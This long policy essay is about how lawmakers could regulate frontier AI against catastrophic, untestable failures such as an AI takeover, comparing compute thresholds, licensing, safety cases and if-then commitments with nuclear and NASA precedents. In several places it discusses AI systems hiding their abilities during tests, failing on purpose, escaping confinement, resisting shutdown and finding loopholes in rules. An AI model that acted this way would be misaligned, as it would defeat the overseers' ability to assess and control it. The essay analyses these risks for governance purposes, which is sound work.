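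Updating the threshold might help, but lawmakers would first have to decide whether to raise or lower it. To cover only the few most advanced developers, they must raise it as computation gets cheaper. But if they want to cover every system with critical capability, they must lower it as training becomes more efficient, because such a system does not become safer when a better one appears. SB 53 calls for advice on keeping the definition at "the frontier of artificial intelligence development", which will usually mean raising the threshold. The legislature warned in its findings that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law. A rule against building misaligned systems with critical capability would have to cover all such systems, so its threshold must go down.

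### Other triggers

Some critics want to drop technical proxies almost entirely. Wang, Selbst and colleagues argue in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2026) that a general-purpose model has too many uses for them all to share one set of risks. Regulators who target the model itself must rely on features such as size and compute, which are easy to measure but poor proxies for most harms. Wang and colleagues would rather regulate particular uses. In *Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance* (2025), Frazier and Reddie compare a heavy Ford truck that a careful driver takes through town at 10 miles per hour with a small Fiat that a teenager drives at 90. The Fiat is more dangerous despite being smaller, so they would judge a model by how people use it and whether its training data suits that use.

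Frazier and Reddie are probably right about hiring software and medical chatbots. An AI takeover is different because the danger may come from the model's own goals, regardless of what its users want, and may arise inside the company before there are any outside users. A rule that applies only once a model is put to a particular use may therefore come too late. Frazier and Reddie accept that compute can still trigger closer scrutiny.

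A trigger based on measured capability comes closer to what matters. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts wrote for the governor, helped to shape SB 53. According to Farella Braun + Martel's *California's New Roadmap for Frontier AI Policy*, the report argued that fixed thresholds can miss risky small models and burden harmless large ones, and it favoured weighing a model's abilities, people's access to it and its behaviour under attack. But testers can measure a model's abilities only once the model exists, and some models hide what they can do. Developers could test partly trained versions, which would give some warning if abilities grow gradually and the model cannot yet hide them.

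Developer size is much easier to check. New York originally used compute to decide which developers counted as large, but Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the state switched to annual revenue above $500 million, as in California. A bipartisan draft federal law uses the same figure, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Revenue shows which firms can afford to comply, but little about what they are building. A laboratory with billions of dollars from investors but nothing yet to sell would not count as large, though it would still have the lighter duties if it crossed the compute threshold.

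Lawmakers can also base coverage on spending. A Michigan bill covers any developer that spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on a single model, according to the Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*. This would cover a laboratory without revenue, but not a developer that found a cheap way to build something dangerous.

What a law covers depends heavily on whether lawmakers join two tests with "and" or with "or". The original RAISE bill required both 10^26 operations and a computing cost above $100 million. LawAI estimates that the computation a dollar buys has historically doubled about every two years. At that rate, if a training run of just over 10^26 operations costs slightly more than $100 million when the law passes, the same run will cost about $25 million four years later, and the law will no longer cover it. SB 1047, an earlier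 Californian bill that the governor vetoed, would have had the same problem. According to an analysis by the California Assembly, a state agency would have set the compute figure from 2027, but the $100 million test would have stayed fixed. If the tests are joined with "or", a developer has to stay below both limits to escape the law, but the law also covers more harmless models.

### Bans defined by their outcome

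The trigger is hardest to define when the rule is a ban. People who want to ban artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do any intellectual work a person can, often say the ban should cover any system that could lead to human extinction. A technology lawyer who supports a ban has objected that this definition cannot work as law, because if only extinction can show that a system was covered, nobody will be left to enforce the ban.

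One reply is that the ban would cover systems that *risk* extinction as well as those that cause it. Existing law already defines some risks this way. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in one of several ways, such as evading its developer's control. A court could apply this definition before anyone died. But someone would have to decide whether a particular risk was material, and experts disagree about whether the danger exists at all. The developer would usually decide first, and it has strong reasons to conclude that the risk is not material.

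The lawyer's alternative is to name *precursors*, measurable abilities or activities without which the catastrophe could not happen. International efforts to control nuclear weapons and missiles work this way. Inspectors treat 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium as a significant quantity, and exporters restrict missiles that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. Officials can check these figures without guessing whether a bomb would end civilisation. For AI, the precursors might include a system's ability to copy itself without help, acquire resources on a large scale or deceive people systematically.

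Ordinary law tolerates vaguer definitions because society can survive the mistakes. If a court confuses manslaughter with murder, the result is unjust but not catastrophic. Multinational companies avoid much of the tax that lawmakers meant them to pay, and the state survives. But a ban on AI systems that could end humanity cannot work if companies avoid 80 percent of it.

The nuclear comparison is helpful, but it makes the AI problem look easier than it is. Physicists can calculate how much plutonium a bomb needs, and inspectors can weigh plutonium reliably. Nobody knows how skilled at self-copying or deception an AI system must be before it can take over, and a system that is good at deception may hide that skill in a test. Outsiders can measure compute, as they can plutonium, but no theory links a given amount of compute to a catastrophe.

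California may soon try another kind of precursor. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced recommendations for mandatory safety standards in November. They would let the state cap the computing power a company gives to AI systems doing AI research, according to Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*. The worry is that such systems could soon design their own successors with little human help. Companies would also have to disclose how much computation they use for AI-run research, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. None of this is law yet, and the legislature returns on December 7.

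This trigger has an advantage over a general compute threshold because it targets an activity that could produce critical capability unexpectedly fast. But drafters would have to define AI research. If a person approves every experiment that an AI proposes, it is unclear whether the AI is doing the research or helping with it, and a company near the cap could employ people mainly to give those approvals.

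### Designing around the list

Developers can use any precise list of precursors to work out what they may still do. Germany, for example, built "pocket battleships" to fit the tonnage limits in the Treaty of Versailles and also understated their weight. An AI developer could train a model until it scored just below the limit for self-copying, or split an ability between two models so that neither reached the limit.

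AI may also make gaps easier to find. Wei Liu and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, trained a fairly small model to pursue goals in simulations governed by real regulations from the past. The model rediscovered about 61 percent of the known loopholes without being asked to look for them. When the researchers closed a loophole, the model found ways around the new wording. Regulators can use the same tools to check their drafts, but a developer needs only one important gap that they missed.

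Some people therefore think leaders should forbid a list of specific things and also forbid any other route to the same result. Many tax systems have a similar provision, called a general anti-avoidance rule, which lets courts cancel the benefit of an arrangement that follows the letter of the law but defeats its purpose. One Tokyo lawyer says Japan's tax authority deliberately keeps some lines vague and punishes companies that exploit the vagueness in bad faith. The Biological Weapons Convention bans biological agents in types and quantities that have "no justification" for peaceful purposes, whatever the agents are and however someone made them.

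A catch-all clause makes it riskier to design around the list, and a ban on untestable failures surely ought to have one. But tax courts apply such clauses to arrangements that already exist, and they can order a company to pay later. To prevent harm, a catch-all for AI would have to make developers ask a regulator before starting anything unusual. The regulator would then need to recognise a new route to critical capability from its description, which would require something close to the missing theory. A test of peaceful purpose would not help much either, since developers could sincerely claim that their purpose is peaceful.

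### Keeping the definition up to date

Drafters can include a *purpose clause*, which states what a definition is for and can tell courts to interpret every provision so that it serves that aim. LawAI recommends one for compute thresholds. There is little evidence on how well these clauses work. A clause would help a judge decide whether an electric wheelchair is a vehicle, but a judge who respects the text could hardly find that 9 × 10^25 exceeds a compute threshold of 10^26. New York lets its AI office demand additional reports if this serves the act's "underlying purpose", but does not let it add models to the definition.

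Lawmakers can also let an agency change the definition. The EU went furthest, since Article 51 obliges the Commission to amend the threshold when technical progress makes this necessary. The Commission was due to brief member states on its plans in September 2025, according to MLex's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. Reviewing the threshold was among its priorities in February 2026, but it put off work on the criteria for systemic risk, as LexisNexis reported in *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission still had not committed to an update, despite requests from experts and governments, and that tens of models would soon pass the threshold, which was chosen in 2023. So even a legal duty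 to update the threshold did not lead to a prompt change. Companies also want to know in advance which rules will apply to them, and frequent changes make this harder.

American controls on AI chips are a better test of speed, because the officials badly wanted to keep up. In October 2022 the Commerce Department began requiring licences to export advanced chips to China. Nvidia, the leading manufacturer, made versions of its A100 and H100 chips that exchanged data with other chips more slowly, and legally sold them in China as the A800 and H800. On 17 October 2023 the department announced a new rule that covered both. It waived the usual 30-day waiting period, and the rule took effect in less than a week. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned that if companies redesigned a chip to get around the new limits, "I'm going to control it the very next day."

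This was about as fast as American rulemaking gets, yet the gap had been open for about a year, and the government could not recall the chips Nvidia had sold in the meantime. Nvidia then designed another chip, the H20, to comply with the 2023 rule, and the government responded with a licence requirement in 2025. Updating the rules worked tolerably well because the aim was to slow China down, and each round did so to some extent. If a rule against an untestable failure has a single gap that lets through a misaligned system with critical capability, the rule's earlier successes don't make up for it.

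Lawmakers who expect to be slow can leave a margin. Suppose they believed that no system could reach critical capability with less than 10^27 operations today, that the necessary computation would fall threefold each year, and that they would need three years to revise the law. A safe threshold would then be

10^27 / 3^3 ≈ 3.7 × 10^25

This is slightly below the estimated training compute of Llama 3 405B. If AI-assisted research made the requirement fall tenfold each year instead, the threshold would have to be 10^24, a tenth of the current European threshold. Nobody knows whether the starting figure of 10^27 is right, so a cautious legislature would set the threshold even lower, and the rule would cover a great many harmless models.

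When a failure is final, over-inclusion is the safer mistake, but Nevada's legislature discovered that it has a limit. People will not tolerate for long a strict rule that applies mostly to the wrong cases, and they may repeal it before it has done any good. Carnegie's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the dilemma for AI policy, in which acting too early can entrench ineffective rules and waiting can leave society exposed. Lawmakers can set a lower threshold if they demand less of the developers above it. For example, a thousand companies might accept filing a short notice before each training run, but they would fight a ban.

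## What a rule can require of a developer

After deciding which developers to cover, a legislature must decide what to require of them. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, sort the options by the stage of a firm's work at which the government intervenes. A *design rule* specifies how the firm must build something. A *performance standard* sets a result and lets the firm choose how to achieve it. A *management-based duty* requires the firm to analyse its own risks, write a plan and, usually, follow it. For example, a government that wants safe chicken could require every processing plant to install a certain chiller, set a maximum bacteria count for the meat, or make each plant work out where its chicken might become contaminated and what to do about it.

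Coglianese and Lazer think the choice depends mainly on two conditions. A design rule is practical if firms work in similar ways and their technology changes slowly, and a performance standard is practical if the regulator can measure the result at a reasonable cost. If neither condition holds, the regulator can still require firms to plan.

### Prescribing a design

A regulator can write a design rule only if it knows of a safe design. Congress knew, for example, that a locked case would make it harder for steamboat operators to override a safety valve. The owner fitted the case, and an inspector could see whether it was there, which made the rule easier to check than almost any other.

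A design rule for alignment would have to name a training method that reliably gives a system the goals its developers intend, and nobody knows one. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) looked for unsolved problems at each stage of managing AI risks. They found no stable scientific consensus and warned that some new safety practices may undermine established ways of managing risk. Most AI risk standards also predate general-purpose models.

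Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, also oppose fixed design rules, but because AI is too varied and changes too fast. If a law banned racial variables from AI models, for example, a model could still discriminate by using postcodes, and the ban might stop developers from checking whether it did. They are writing about all of AI, from film recommendations to cancer screening. Variety matters less for a rule about critical capability, because only a few companies build the most capable models and they train them in broadly similar ways. Regulators could probably handle that much variety if anyone knew what the rule should require.

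Rules that require a particular design are especially risky when regulators can't use earlier failures to correct them. A compulsory alignment method might work well in every weaker system and fail only in one with critical capability. By then, every developer's systems would share the same flaw because the law required the method.

Legislatures can still prescribe measures that engineers understand. A law could require developers to keep model weights on well-protected computers, or to run AI agents only on networks with no route to the internet. Coglianese and Crum accept such targeted rules alongside broader duties. These rules make it harder for a misaligned system to do damage, but they don't correct the misalignment.

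### Prescribing a result

A regulator can set a performance standard without knowing how to build a safe system, but it must know what to measure and what level is acceptable. Under the steamboat inspectors' pressure test, for example, an owner could build the boiler however he liked, as long as it passed.

Some AI rules already resemble this. A recommended Chinese standard from 2025, described in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026), sets numerical pass marks for generative AI and covers 31 categories of risk, including discrimination and forbidden content. A pass mark makes sense here because testers can put questions to a model and count the bad answers. Coglianese and Crum likewise think a car's AI-assisted brakes should pass the same test as any other brakes. They are more doubtful about general-purpose models, which have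 too many uses for any one set of tests.

The obvious performance standard for an untestable failure is that no AI system takes over. Like a ban on systems that would cause extinction, this standard would give the regulator nothing to measure until it was too late to act. Food inspectors have a milder version of this problem, because laboratory results sometimes arrive after the meat has been shipped, but they can use those results when they inspect the next batch.

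Developers sometimes write such standards for themselves. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) report in *Who Can Say No?* that Microsoft AI published a draft code in September 2026 under which its models must never resist correction or shutdown. They call this the right rule for the machine but point out that it does not specify which person decides to shut the model down. The rule is also hard to enforce in advance, because an inspector could catch a model resisting shutdown but could not establish that it never would.

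A regulator could set a pass mark for a substitute measure, such as behaviour in staged tests, but that measure may be wrong. Failures would normally reveal this. Without them, a developer's clean record grows, and people may trust the test more every year whether or not it measures the right thing.

When nobody can measure whether a standard has been met, it can become a rule about process, as happened in aviation. Once the authorities accepted good practice and documentation for software, the billion-hour rule still prescribed a result on paper, but in practice it regulated how manufacturers managed their work.

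### Prescribing a plan

The best-known management-based duty is the food industry's Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP). A food plant draws a flow chart of its production and lists what could go wrong at each step. It marks the points where it can remove or reduce a hazard, sets a limit for each point and decides how often to check it. It writes down what staff will do if a limit is exceeded, and keeps records that inspectors can read.

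The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) imposed this duty on meat and poultry plants in 1996 because inspectors could not detect microbes by looking at carcasses and smelling them. American regulators had already imposed a similar duty on firms that handle dangerous chemicals, after an accident in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people in 1984. That earlier duty covered more than 25,000 sites, from oil refineries to sewage works, and no agency could have designed a safe process for each.

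To require planning, a regulator needs to know much less than for the other two kinds of rule. It needs a general idea of the goal and of what a good plan contains. Coglianese and Crum cite studies that found lower levels of toxic air pollution in American states that required such planning, and fewer foodborne illnesses after HACCP was introduced. But researchers knew that the planning helped because they could measure both results.

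Compliance is harder to check. The US Food and Drug Administration could visit fish processors only once a year, and about half the time the product line chosen for inspection was not running, so the inspector only read the paperwork. Three years after the duty took effect, most fish processors still had plans that broke the rules. USDA inspectors were always in the meat plants, but they could judge only whether staff followed a plan, not whether the plan was good. The two largest inspection offices said that reviewing every plan could take up to five more years.

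Firms also have a reason to leave out hazards. Coglianese and Lazer point out that a firm gains little by listing one that inspectors would probably miss, especially if it is expensive to fix. This is a problem because regulators rely on management-based duties precisely when firms know about hazards that inspectors don't.

Coglianese and Lazer say that a regulator has more reason to approve plans in advance when it is unclear what a good plan looks like, but that this is practical only when there are not too many sites. Canada, for example, approves fish processors' plans in advance, while the United States does not. For frontier AI, nobody can say exactly what a good plan looks like and there are very few developers, so approval in advance looks both useful and practical. The agency would still need people who could judge a plan's substance, and the USDA lacked such people even for meat.

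A more serious problem is that management-based duties assume the firm knows how to control its hazards, or can find out. A meat plant can set a cooking temperature because microbiologists know what heat kills salmonella. An AI developer knows far more about its model than a regulator does, but it does not know a limit that would keep the model from becoming misaligned, and it may not be able to find one.

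Coglianese and Crum compare the duty to a leash, which gives a dog some freedom as long as a person holds the other end. They consider the case of an AI that defies both the firm and the regulator, and suggest that more dangerous tools need stronger leashes, such as closer monitoring or official approval of the firm's plan. This seems right for most AI, but a leash works only if the owner can hold the dog, and a firm may be unable to control a system with critical capability.

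If a developer never has a failure to learn from, any hazard it overlooked will stay missing from its plan. Food companies learn of hazards they missed when customers fall ill and tell them. An AI company can revise its plan every year, hire auditors and follow every step, and still have no evidence that the steps would stop a takeover.

### What the law requires in December 2026

The main laws on frontier AI in the EU, California and New York mostly impose management-based duties. They require developers to write a safety plan, usually called a framework, and to tell the authorities when something goes wrong.

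| | EU code of practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Adopt a safety and security framework before a model goes on the market | Write, publish and follow a framework | Write, publish and follow a framework |
| Fastest reporting deadline | 2 days, for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 24 hours, for imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours, for safety incidents |
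| Maximum penalty | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

The European code is voluntary, but the AI Act imposes binding duties. A developer whose model poses systemic risk under the Act can show that it complies by following the code's safety chapter or in some other way. According to the European Commission, the chapter concerns only the small number of companies with the most advanced models. It lists four catastrophic risks to consider: biological and similar weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

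According to Zhang and colleagues, a framework under the code must sort models into risk tiers by measurable abilities, and at least one tier must describe abilities that no current model has. Developers must estimate when they might build a model beyond their highest tier. They must also choose "trigger points", such as an amount of training compute or a wider group of users, at which they will run further tests. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information or access to a model and to order a recall. A recall removes a product from the market, but it may come too late if the company was using the dangerous system internally.

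California requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they test models for dangerous abilities, including the ability to evade the developer's control, and what precautions they will take if a model has them. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty if a company fails to publish a framework or report a critical incident, according to the law firm Steptoe. The law does not require anyone to approve the framework beforehand.

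Legislators weakened the Californian bill before they passed it. An analysis by the California Legislature notes that they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also excluded risk assessments of models in internal use from the public disclosures, so developers send only confidential summaries to the state's emergency office. For some kinds of incident, they required developers to report only if harm resulted, so the state may not hear of some near misses.

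A $1 million fine is at most 0.2 percent of a large developer's yearly revenue, since a developer counts as large under the law only if that revenue is above $500 million. For a company of that size, the European maximum would be at least 15 times higher. Bad publicity may worry the companies more than either fine. But these laws only require a developer to have a policy on building systems whose goals it cannot verify, and none of them requires it to stop building such a system.

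### If-then commitments

Developers and legislators use *if-then commitments* to write rules for systems that do not exist yet. A developer promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model reaches a certain ability. For example, if a model could substantially help an amateur make a biological weapon, the developer will protect the model's weights against theft and block requests for such help before releasing it. Zhang and colleagues call a set of these promises a frontier safety policy and want China to make such policies compulsory. In 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a similar scheme, with yellow lines as early warnings and red lines for unacceptable risk.

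People who disagree about the future can accept the same commitment. Someone who thinks no model will ever reach the threshold expects the commitment to require little more than some testing, while someone who thinks one will reach it next year gets a safeguard. The developer also chooses its response before it has a valuable product waiting for release. For much the same reason, as Rosenbacke and colleagues point out, stock exchanges decide in advance which price movements will halt trading.

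The threshold needs a margin, because developers test only now and then and safeguards take time to build. Suppose that the length of the tasks a model can do unaided doubles every d months, that the developer tests every t months, and that the safeguard takes b months to build. If training continues in the meantime, the model's task length could grow by a factor of

2^((t + b) / d)

between the last test below the trigger and the day the safeguard is ready. Suppose, as an illustration, that d is three months, t is three and b is nine. The factor is then 2^4, or 16. If the real danger begins at tasks that take a person 160 hours, the developer must set its trigger at 10. But if it stops training when a model crosses the trigger and waits for the safeguard, b drops out. The factor falls to 2, and the trigger can be as high as 80 hours. The promise to stop therefore replaces most of the margin.

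An if-then rule assumes that tests reveal the dangerous ability and that somebody knows a safeguard against it. For biological weapons, developers know roughly what the safeguards are, even if they do not work perfectly. For a misaligned system that could take over, the "if" is hard to measure and nobody knows which safeguard to write after the "then". A developer could write "stop", which needs no further science. Otherwise it has to write that it will adopt adequate safeguards when the time comes, which is hardly a rule.

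### Whether a developer's own threshold binds it

Anthropic has one of the oldest policies of this kind, and its revisions show how such a commitment can change. The first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from September 2023, set out safety levels modelled on those of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. The company promised to pause training if its safeguards could not keep up with its models' capabilities. A revision in October 2024 added a threshold for AI that could automate or greatly accelerate AI research.

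In May 2025 Anthropic applied its third safety level for the first time, when it released Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model had crossed the threshold for helping people make weapons, but it could no longer rule this out. It treated that doubt as a reason for caution, as a rule about irreversible harm should.

The February 2026 version instead dropped the company's promise to pause even if other companies did not. The company argued that pausing would do little good if its competitors carried on. That may well be true, but the original promise would have mattered most when competitors carried on.

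In November 2026, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", rather than on what it had observed from current models. The policy allows this because the threshold applies if the company observes or expects the acceleration.

A threshold based on what a developer expects makes sense when a failure can't be tested for, because waiting to observe the danger may mean waiting too long. It worked here in that the company declared the threshold met before current models required it to. But outsiders can check an expectation even less well than a test result. A less candid company with the same policy could have said it expected nothing unusual, and that would have been hard to disprove.

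A threshold partly binds a company even if the company can rewrite it. Under SB 53, a large developer must follow the framework it has published, and if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law doesn't let a company quietly ignore its own policy, but it does let the company lower its standards openly, and the pressure to do so will be strongest when a threshold is about to restrict it. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that at most laboratories, outsiders can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything. They would like companies to name the person who can stop a system and say whether anyone has ever used or tested that power.

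Developers need some freedom to revise their policies. Nobody in 2023 could have written good thresholds for the models of 2026, and a company that discovers a mistake in its policy should fix it. A legislature could let developers tighten a threshold at once but require a regulator's approval before they loosen one. Coglianese and Crum suggest official approval of plans for the most dangerous tools. A waiting period would also help, by preventing a developer from loosening a threshold in the same week that its model crossed it.

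### NASA's quarantine against Moon germs

In the 1960s, NASA had to write a safety procedure for a hazard nobody had ever seen. Some scientists thought the Moon might harbour microbes that astronauts could bring back, which could start a pandemic or otherwise damage life on Earth. NASA could not test this beforehand, because only a mission to the Moon could bring back samples.

NASA planned to isolate the astronauts, their capsule and their rocks for about three weeks, and built the Lunar Receiving Laboratory in Houston to do it. The effort cost well over $100 million, according to Degroot (2023). The Interagency Committee on Back Contamination oversaw the arrangements. In Coglianese and Lazer's terms, NASA had a management plan and outside reviewers.

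The weakest point was the landing at sea. After splashdown, the capsule drew in fresh air through a valve and blew used air out, so any microbes on board could escape. In October 1968 the committee asked for a filter on the valve. NASA's engineers objected that a good filter would leave the crew with too little air, and that attaching it in rough seas would endanger the recovery team.

According to NASA's own history, *Where No Man Has Gone Before*, the committee's chairman, David Sencer, wrote to the head of NASA in April 1969 that a leak at this point would make the rest of the expensive quarantine useless. The committee had considered recommending a delay to the first landing. Instead it asked for filters on later missions, and on the first one only if they would not delay it. In May it found NASA's plans generally acceptable for the first landing, although it still wanted to see more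 tests. NASA relied on the crew to vacuum up the dust, and on the way home it used the cabin's canisters, which were designed to absorb carbon dioxide, to filter the air.

Apollo 11 landed on the Moon that July. The capsule vented itself during its descent to Earth, and the crew opened the hatch in the Pacific. In Houston, glove boxes and sterilising machines cracked, leaked or flooded, and 24 workers had to go into quarantine after contact with lunar material, according to the Deccan Herald's report on Degroot's study. The rules also allowed staff to break isolation in a medical emergency, so if a lunar germ had made an astronaut gravely ill, they would have taken him to hospital.

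The National Research Council's *The Quarantine and Certification of Martian Samples* (2002) concluded that the lunar quarantine "would have to be judged a failure". If the samples had contained deadly microbes, they would have infected the Earth in both the Pacific and Houston. Many of the laboratory's scientists thought the Moon was obviously sterile and knew that the capsule had already been open to the sea, so they saw little point in enduring the inconvenience. Many breaches went unreported.

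In NASA's defence, the scientists were right about the Moon, and the agency had to weigh a very small risk to the Earth against a more obvious risk that astronauts would suffocate or drown. People at AI companies have more reason to take the risk seriously. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent. Staff who believe that are more likely to follow a tedious procedure than geologists who thought there was no danger.

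But deadlines create much the same pressure. In a 1965 memo, a NASA official wrote that the agency was morally obliged to prevent contamination even if this affected the mission's weight, cost or schedule. Four years later, NASA launched on time despite knowing about the open valve. An AI company that publishes a threshold years in advance is making a similar promise, which it may have to keep when its model is finished and it faces several competitors.

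NASA could not have used the quarantine's record to correct it either. The astronauts stayed healthy and no epidemic followed, but that would have happened with a good procedure, a bad one or none. Degroot writes that the protocol "looked like a success only because it was not needed". The useful evidence came from rehearsals before the flight. In a March 1969 simulation, containment failed in every laboratory in the building. For the samples that NASA hopes to bring back from Mars, the National Research Council recommended a management structure in which nobody can overrule the quarantine for operational convenience.

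## Requiring evidence of safety before a system is built

NASA's quarantine committee could object to the open valve but lacked a licensing authority's power to stop the launch. Under a licensing law, anyone who wants to build or operate something dangerous must first give an official evidence that it is safe enough, and the official must agree. Who has to supply the evidence matters most when there is little of it, as is nearly always the case for a failure that cannot be tested. The developer can then usually proceed if the government has to show that the system is dangerous, but must usually wait if the developer has to show that it is safe.

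*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes how governments could introduce a requirement for approval before training in stages. Companies would begin by notifying the government of large training runs. Later they would also submit a risk assessment covering the abilities they expect, their security and their plans for testing. Eventually they would need approval before starting a run, as people already do for rocket launches and some dangerous biological experiments, and regulators would give it only if they were satisfied that the risk was low. Regulators would then use independent tests of the finished model to decide whether to allow its release. Governments could enforce this by refusing advanced chips to companies that did not take part. Belfield acknowledges that the scheme depends on frontier training continuing to need enormous data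 centres.

The hard part is deciding what evidence should satisfy the regulator. Nuclear regulators had to decide this for reactors when hardly any existed.

### Licensing reactors before there was a record

The US Congress opened nuclear power to private companies in 1954. Applicants needed a permit from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to build a plant and later a licence to operate it, and the AEC asked for "reasonable assurance" that the plant would not put the public at undue risk. Because there were no power-plant accidents to count, engineers imagined the worst one they found believable, which they called the *design-basis accident*. For a water-cooled reactor, this was usually a sudden, complete break in the largest cooling pipe. Engineers calculated how much heat and radioactivity would follow, and the applicant had to show that the plant's emergency systems would keep the public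 safe. They assumed that a plant able to survive this accident would also survive anything milder.

They also relied on *defence in depth*, which means several barriers in a row. Metal tubes hold the fuel, a thick steel vessel holds the tubes, a containment building surrounds the vessel, and early plants stood well away from cities. Each barrier protects people if engineers have misjudged another one.

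Two-stage licensing let the AEC postpone difficult questions. In 1956 the AEC's own expert committee said it knew too little to be sure that Fermi 1, an experimental reactor planned near Detroit, would be safe. The AEC allowed construction anyway, reasoning that it could settle the safety question before the reactor started. Trade unions sued, and the Supreme Court sided with the AEC in 1961. The two dissenting judges feared that once a company had spent millions on a reactor, the AEC would find it hard to resist pressure to approve its operation. In 1966 a piece of metal came loose from plates that the designers had added late, as a precaution in case the fuel melted. It blocked the flow of coolant and some of the fuel melted, though nobody was hurt.

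A reactor without fuel is harmless, so the AEC could wait for more evidence during construction. An AI developer has no equivalent period, because a model might already be dangerous during training or when it is first used inside the company. The developer would therefore have to provide almost all the evidence of safety before training begins.

Engineers also have to judge which accidents are believable enough to be design-basis accidents. In 1975 a large study for the AEC's successor, led by Norman Rasmussen of MIT, tried to calculate probabilities instead, using a method called *probabilistic risk assessment*. Analysts start from an initial failure and ask at each stage whether the next safety system works. If a certain pipe leaks once in 1,000 reactor-years and emergency cooling fails once in 100 attempts, that sequence would melt the core once in 100,000 reactor-years. Rasmussen's team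 added up the probabilities of all the sequences they could think of and estimated about one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years.

Reviewers later found the method useful but concluded that the team had greatly understated its uncertainty, and in January 1979 the regulator withdrew its endorsement of the summary. Two months later a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. Designers had concentrated on large pipe breaks, but the method had led Rasmussen's team to warn that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk.

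The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years. Rasmussen's figure implies about one core melt in that time, but there have been five in large power reactors, one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. A single tsunami caused all three at Fukushima, so it is fairer to count three accidents. If the expected number is one, three or more will occur about 8 percent of the time. The study also covered only plants in the United States, which have had one such accident in roughly 5,000 reactor-years. The estimate may have been a few times too optimistic, or the industry may have been unlucky. Either way, the estimate has held up respectably, and operating experience supports it far better than it could support Westinghouse's claim of one melt in 2.4 million years for its AP1000.

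But Rasmussen's team could draw on nearly two decades of operating experience and on records of how often valves, pumps and pipes fail. Even so, the calculations for a particular plant could leave out a critical hazard. Fukushima's owner had prepared for a wave of about 6 metres, and the wave that arrived was more than twice as high and flooded the backup generators of several reactors at once. Nobody has failure rates for the parts of an AI system's goals, or knows whether goals have parts in the way a reactor does.

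### A safety case for a training run

Some regulators ask the applicant for a *safety case*, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. British law began requiring one for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha explosion killed 167 people in 1988. The operator has to explain why the platform is safe, not just complete an equipment checklist, and the regulator looks for mistakes in the explanation.

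A very small safety case for an AI training run might look like this.

**Claim.** Training this model and using it inside the company will not allow it to take control from people.

**Argument.** The claim holds if the model will be too weak to defeat the company's safeguards, or if it will not try to.

**Evidence.**

| What the developer must show | Evidence it could offer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
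| The finished model's abilities will stay below a stated limit | Trends from smaller models, and tests of partly trained versions during the run | Abilities may jump, or the model may hide them |
| A model below that limit cannot defeat the safeguards | Attacks on the safeguards by experts and by other models | The attackers may miss a route |
| A model above that limit will not try | Good behaviour in tests, a description of the training, findings from interpretability | All the evidence comes from situations in which the model could not take over |

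The last row depends on a further premise, that whatever made the model behave well in tests will also make it behave well when it has a real opportunity to behave badly. Researchers cannot currently support that premise with nearly the confidence a regulator would want. Writing out the safety case is still worthwhile because it lets a regulator see exactly where the evidence stops, which a developer could leave out of an ordinary safety plan.

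A developer can support the claim that a model is too weak to cause harm much better than the claim that it will not try. If a model cannot write a working computer worm in a sealed laboratory, it cannot write one outside the laboratory either. Researchers can make the test stricter by giving the model tools, training it on the task and rewarding success. If it still fails by a wide margin, it is probably unable to do the task. A model could fail on purpose, but it would have to keep failing while training pushed it to succeed. Willingness is harder to test because it may depend on whether the opportunity to cause harm is real, and researchers cannot safely give the model a real opportunity.

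A developer who argues that a system is too weak to be dangerous must make the argument again whenever they train a stronger model or give the old one better tools. For a system with critical capability, the argument is false by definition. Confinement could extend it for a while, since a model that would be dangerous in the open may still be unable to escape a well-built enclosure. But people want to use these models, and each connection that makes a model useful also weakens the enclosure. A strict regulator would therefore approve weak systems fairly easily but refuse every system above some level of ability.

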